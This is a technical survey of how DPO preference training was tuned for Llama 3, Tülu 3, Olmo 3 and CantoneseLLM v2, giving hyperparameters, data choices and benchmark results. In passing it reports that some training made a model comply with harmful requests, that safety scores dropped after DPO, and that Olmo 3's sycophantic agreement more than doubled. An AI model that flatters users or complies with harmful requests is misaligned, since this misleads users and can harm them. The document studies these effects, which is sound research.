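According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used DPO with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Responses in its preference data averaged 284 tokens, so the loss gradient nearly vanished once the margin between chosen and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model, reached about 0.18 nats per token. That margin is smaller than in the DPO runs that left Llama-2-7B undamaged. The learning rate looks less cautious, since SimPO's developers warn that the same rate can make models trained with their loss incoherent.

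Meta made two changes to the loss. The first leaves special formatting tokens out of both responses' scores, including the headers that separate turns in a conversation and the token that ends a response. When these tokens counted towards the loss, Meta saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta attributes this to the same tokens appearing in both responses, so that the loss pushes their probability up and down at once.

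This fits what Yuan and colleagues found about shared endings, since the end token comes after the two responses have diverged. A model that rarely produces the end token keeps writing, often repeating itself. If the upward push is stronger, the model may stop too early. Masking removes only the direct push on these tokens, so their probabilities can still change.

The second change adds an SFT term on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2. Meta added it to preserve the format of answers and to keep the probability of the chosen responses from falling, the problem *Smaug* had described.

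Meta reports no scores from runs without these two changes, so it adopted them as safeguards without showing that they were necessary. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a related idea on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found that leaving very common tokens out of the DPO score improved results on several benchmarks. But Meta masks a different set of tokens, and better benchmark scores don't show that its mask prevents repetition. In other work, the SFT term helped pretrained Llama-2-7B but held back a finished Llama 3.1 chat model.

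### New pairs in each round

Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, annotators compared responses from two models, rated how much better the preferred one was, and sometimes edited it to improve it. DPO used mainly the newest pairs, which came from the best models of earlier rounds and so resembled what the current model would write. Meta trained the reward model on all the pairs collected so far.

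Meta also discarded pairs in which the preferred response was only slightly or marginally better. This rule would probably remove many pairs of two refusals, which are often about equally good. Training on such pairs made Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, but Meta doesn't give avoiding this as a reason for the rule.

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 models, provides better evidence for fresh data. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used the same prompts to compare pairs written entirely by other models with pairs in which the SFT checkpoint had written one of the responses. Including the checkpoint's own responses gave a higher average score after DPO. The final data for the 8B model included 19,444 pairs with a response from the checkpoint, about 7% of the total, so even a recipe that benefits from fresh data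 can use mostly off-policy pairs.

### Tülu 3's tests of beta and training length

For most Tülu 3 pairs, four models answered each prompt and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* puts the cost of GPT-4o's ratings at about $10,000.

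Lambert and colleagues chose the loss and settings by training an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback. The table gives learning rates in units of 10⁻⁷. The demand column, in nats per token, is calculated from the settings.

| Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Passes | Demand | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 51.8 |
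| SimPO | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 | 3 | about 0.3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0.3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 57.3 |

With three passes at the higher learning rate, the score rose steadily as beta increased and demand fell. This independently supports the idea that a lower demand does less damage, although a lower benchmark score is not the same as collapse. At a beta of 5, stopping after one pass instead of three added 3.9 points, and cutting the learning rate to a fifth added 2.7.

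The case for length normalization is weaker. With three passes at the same learning rate, ordinary DPO scored 55.2, and the length-normalized loss scored between 46.8 and 55.7 depending on beta. The comparison doesn't include a single-pass run of ordinary DPO, which might have done as well as the winning setup. Later work has nonetheless copied the winning settings. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, used the length-normalized loss on eight SFT checkpoints, with a beta of 5 for seven of them.

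The final Tülu 3 runs used a beta of 5 and one pass through the data, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70B model. At 70B, the higher rate scored 1.6 points better on one mix of pairs, but the lower rate scored 3.2 points better on another. Changing only the random seed during SFT had moved the 70B model's average by up to 2.6 points, so the 1.6-point gap could easily be chance.

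Lambert and colleagues also expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by pairing the same responses in new combinations. This did not improve the average score, and scores on GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly. Adding pairs with new prompts did help.

### Olmo 3's pairs and stopping point

Ai2 trained two kinds of Olmo 3 model, each in 7 and 32 billion parameter sizes. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. In the Think preference data, Qwen3-32B generated every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The Instruct data had 125,000 pairs from the same two models, 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and about 10,000 longer conversations.

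*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its judged pairs at first did no better than the older OLMo 2 preference data, with average scores of 55.4 and 55.5, despite a newer judge and stronger models writing the answers. The developers suspected that all the answers were too good to contrast with one another. They then made sure that a weak model answered every prompt and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, which raised the score to 57.4. Training on two-model pairs alone gave 57.6, and combining both kinds of pairs gave 60.4, compared with 51.9 for the SFT checkpoint. Because these runs compare the data directly, they support the choice of pairs much better than the final model's scores do.

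In another test, further SFT on the chosen responses lowered a 7B Think checkpoint's average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. An SFT term like Llama 3's might therefore have hurt this model, because it would also have trained the model to imitate those responses.

Each run made one pass through its data, so the developers controlled the length of training by varying the number of pairs. They also varied the learning rate. In tests for the Instruct models, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Scores on AIME 2024, a competition maths test, were still improving when the other two began to fall. No single stopping point suited every skill, so the developers chose checkpoints by running their full set of benchmarks and reading the models' answers to a fixed set of questions. *WildTrace*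 (2026), an outside study, later repeated the 7B Instruct stage with one pass, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 5.

In a fifth of the two-model pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, so for chat prompts and longer conversations the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered maths scores after DPO, but the resulting model, which gave shorter answers, did better after reinforcement learning. Models trained without the filter showed signs of instability earlier during reinforcement learning. The developers suggest that concise answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit on the 7B model's responses.

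### Scores before and after DPO

The table shows scores for the SFT checkpoint before and after DPO. MATH is a set of competition problems, IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and the safety score averages several tests. Ai2 changed its test settings between the two families, so the scores are comparable only within each row.

| Model | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
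|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 31.5 → 42.0 | 72.8 → 81.1 | 12.4 → 33.5 | 93.1 → 87.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 53.7 → 62.3 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 94.4 → 89.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 63.4 → 59.9 | 82.4 → 85.0 | 30.4 → 49.8 | 87.7 → 85.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 65.1 → 79.6 | 81.7 → 82.0 | 21.8 → 43.3 | 89.5 → 89.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 74.4 → 86.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 | 92.1 → 88.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 94.4 → 92.4 | 77.9 → 75.9 | 43.9 → 50.6 | 65.8 → 67.7 |
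| Olmo 3 32B Think | 95.6 → 95.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 64.8 → 65.3 |

Chat scores rose for every model and maths scores for most. Tülu 3 8B also gained 8.1 points on GSM8K.

Average safety scores, however, fell for the larger Olmo Instruct model and for all three Tülu 3 models, even though the pool of prompts for Tülu 3's preference data included harmful requests. These drops are far smaller than those in the refusal experiments, but we can't tell from an average over several tests which kinds of request the models handled worse.

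Benchmarks can also miss a change in behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user to please them, more than doubled after DPO, and that the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on the two-model pairs, so the source of the data matters here too.

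### Longer answers in CantoneseLLM v2

In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used DPO to repair models that SFT had damaged. They had adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to answer and reason in Cantonese. After SFT, the 8B model skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of responses. The 30B model often reached an answer and then kept rechecking it, and 24.9% of its benchmark responses hit the 16,384-token limit.

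Each SFT model wrote four responses to every prompt. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rated them, and a formula combined the ratings with the language of the reasoning and the length of the response. The chosen response also had to contain a longer final answer than the rejected one. This produced 12,204 pairs for the 8B model and 14,679 for the 30B model.

DPO fixed much of the original problem. The 8B model's average score rose from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of what it had lost in SFT. In the 30B model, the share of responses that hit the token limit fell to 12.5%, and the MMLU score rose by 15.9 points.

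But the 30B model also stopped following the required answer format. The benchmark asked for only the letter of the correct option, and the share of answers in this form fell from 99% before SFT to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, the score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 because 29 of the 84 responses didn't begin with an option letter. Some of those responses may well have contained the right answer, so the scores may understate how many questions the model answered correctly.

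Cheng and colleagues blame the preference pairs, which rewarded length and gave no credit for following the format. This is plausible, since their rule always preferred the longer answer. However, they ran DPO only once per model and didn't try another rule, so they haven't isolated the cause. The models wrote all of their own training responses, but this didn't prevent the problem.

### DPO as a step before reinforcement learning

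Developers have used DPO partly because it takes less compute than PPO. In Lambert and colleagues' comparison, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one and reached similar scores. Meta also found that DPO needed less compute for large models and produced models that followed instructions better.

*Olmo 3* reports that most open reasoning models had skipped preference training by late 2025 because their developers saw it mainly as a way to match human tastes. SmolLM3 was an exception. Ai2 kept DPO because it improved reasoning and gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the 7B Think model averaged 74.1 with DPO and 71.9 without it, in one run of each. Cheng and colleagues also followed DPO with reinforcement learning, which raised the 30B model's average from 64.2 to 73.2.

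*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a later Ai2 model with a different architecture, which combines attention with recurrent layers. Ai2 trained its preliminary chat version with two stages of SFT and then DPO, using the same preference pairs as for the Olmo 3 Instruct models. The data for the earlier reasoning SFT stage differed from Olmo 3's only in that it added tool-use examples. Comparing the two 7B models before and after DPO could therefore help show whether architecture affects how well a model tolerates preference training.
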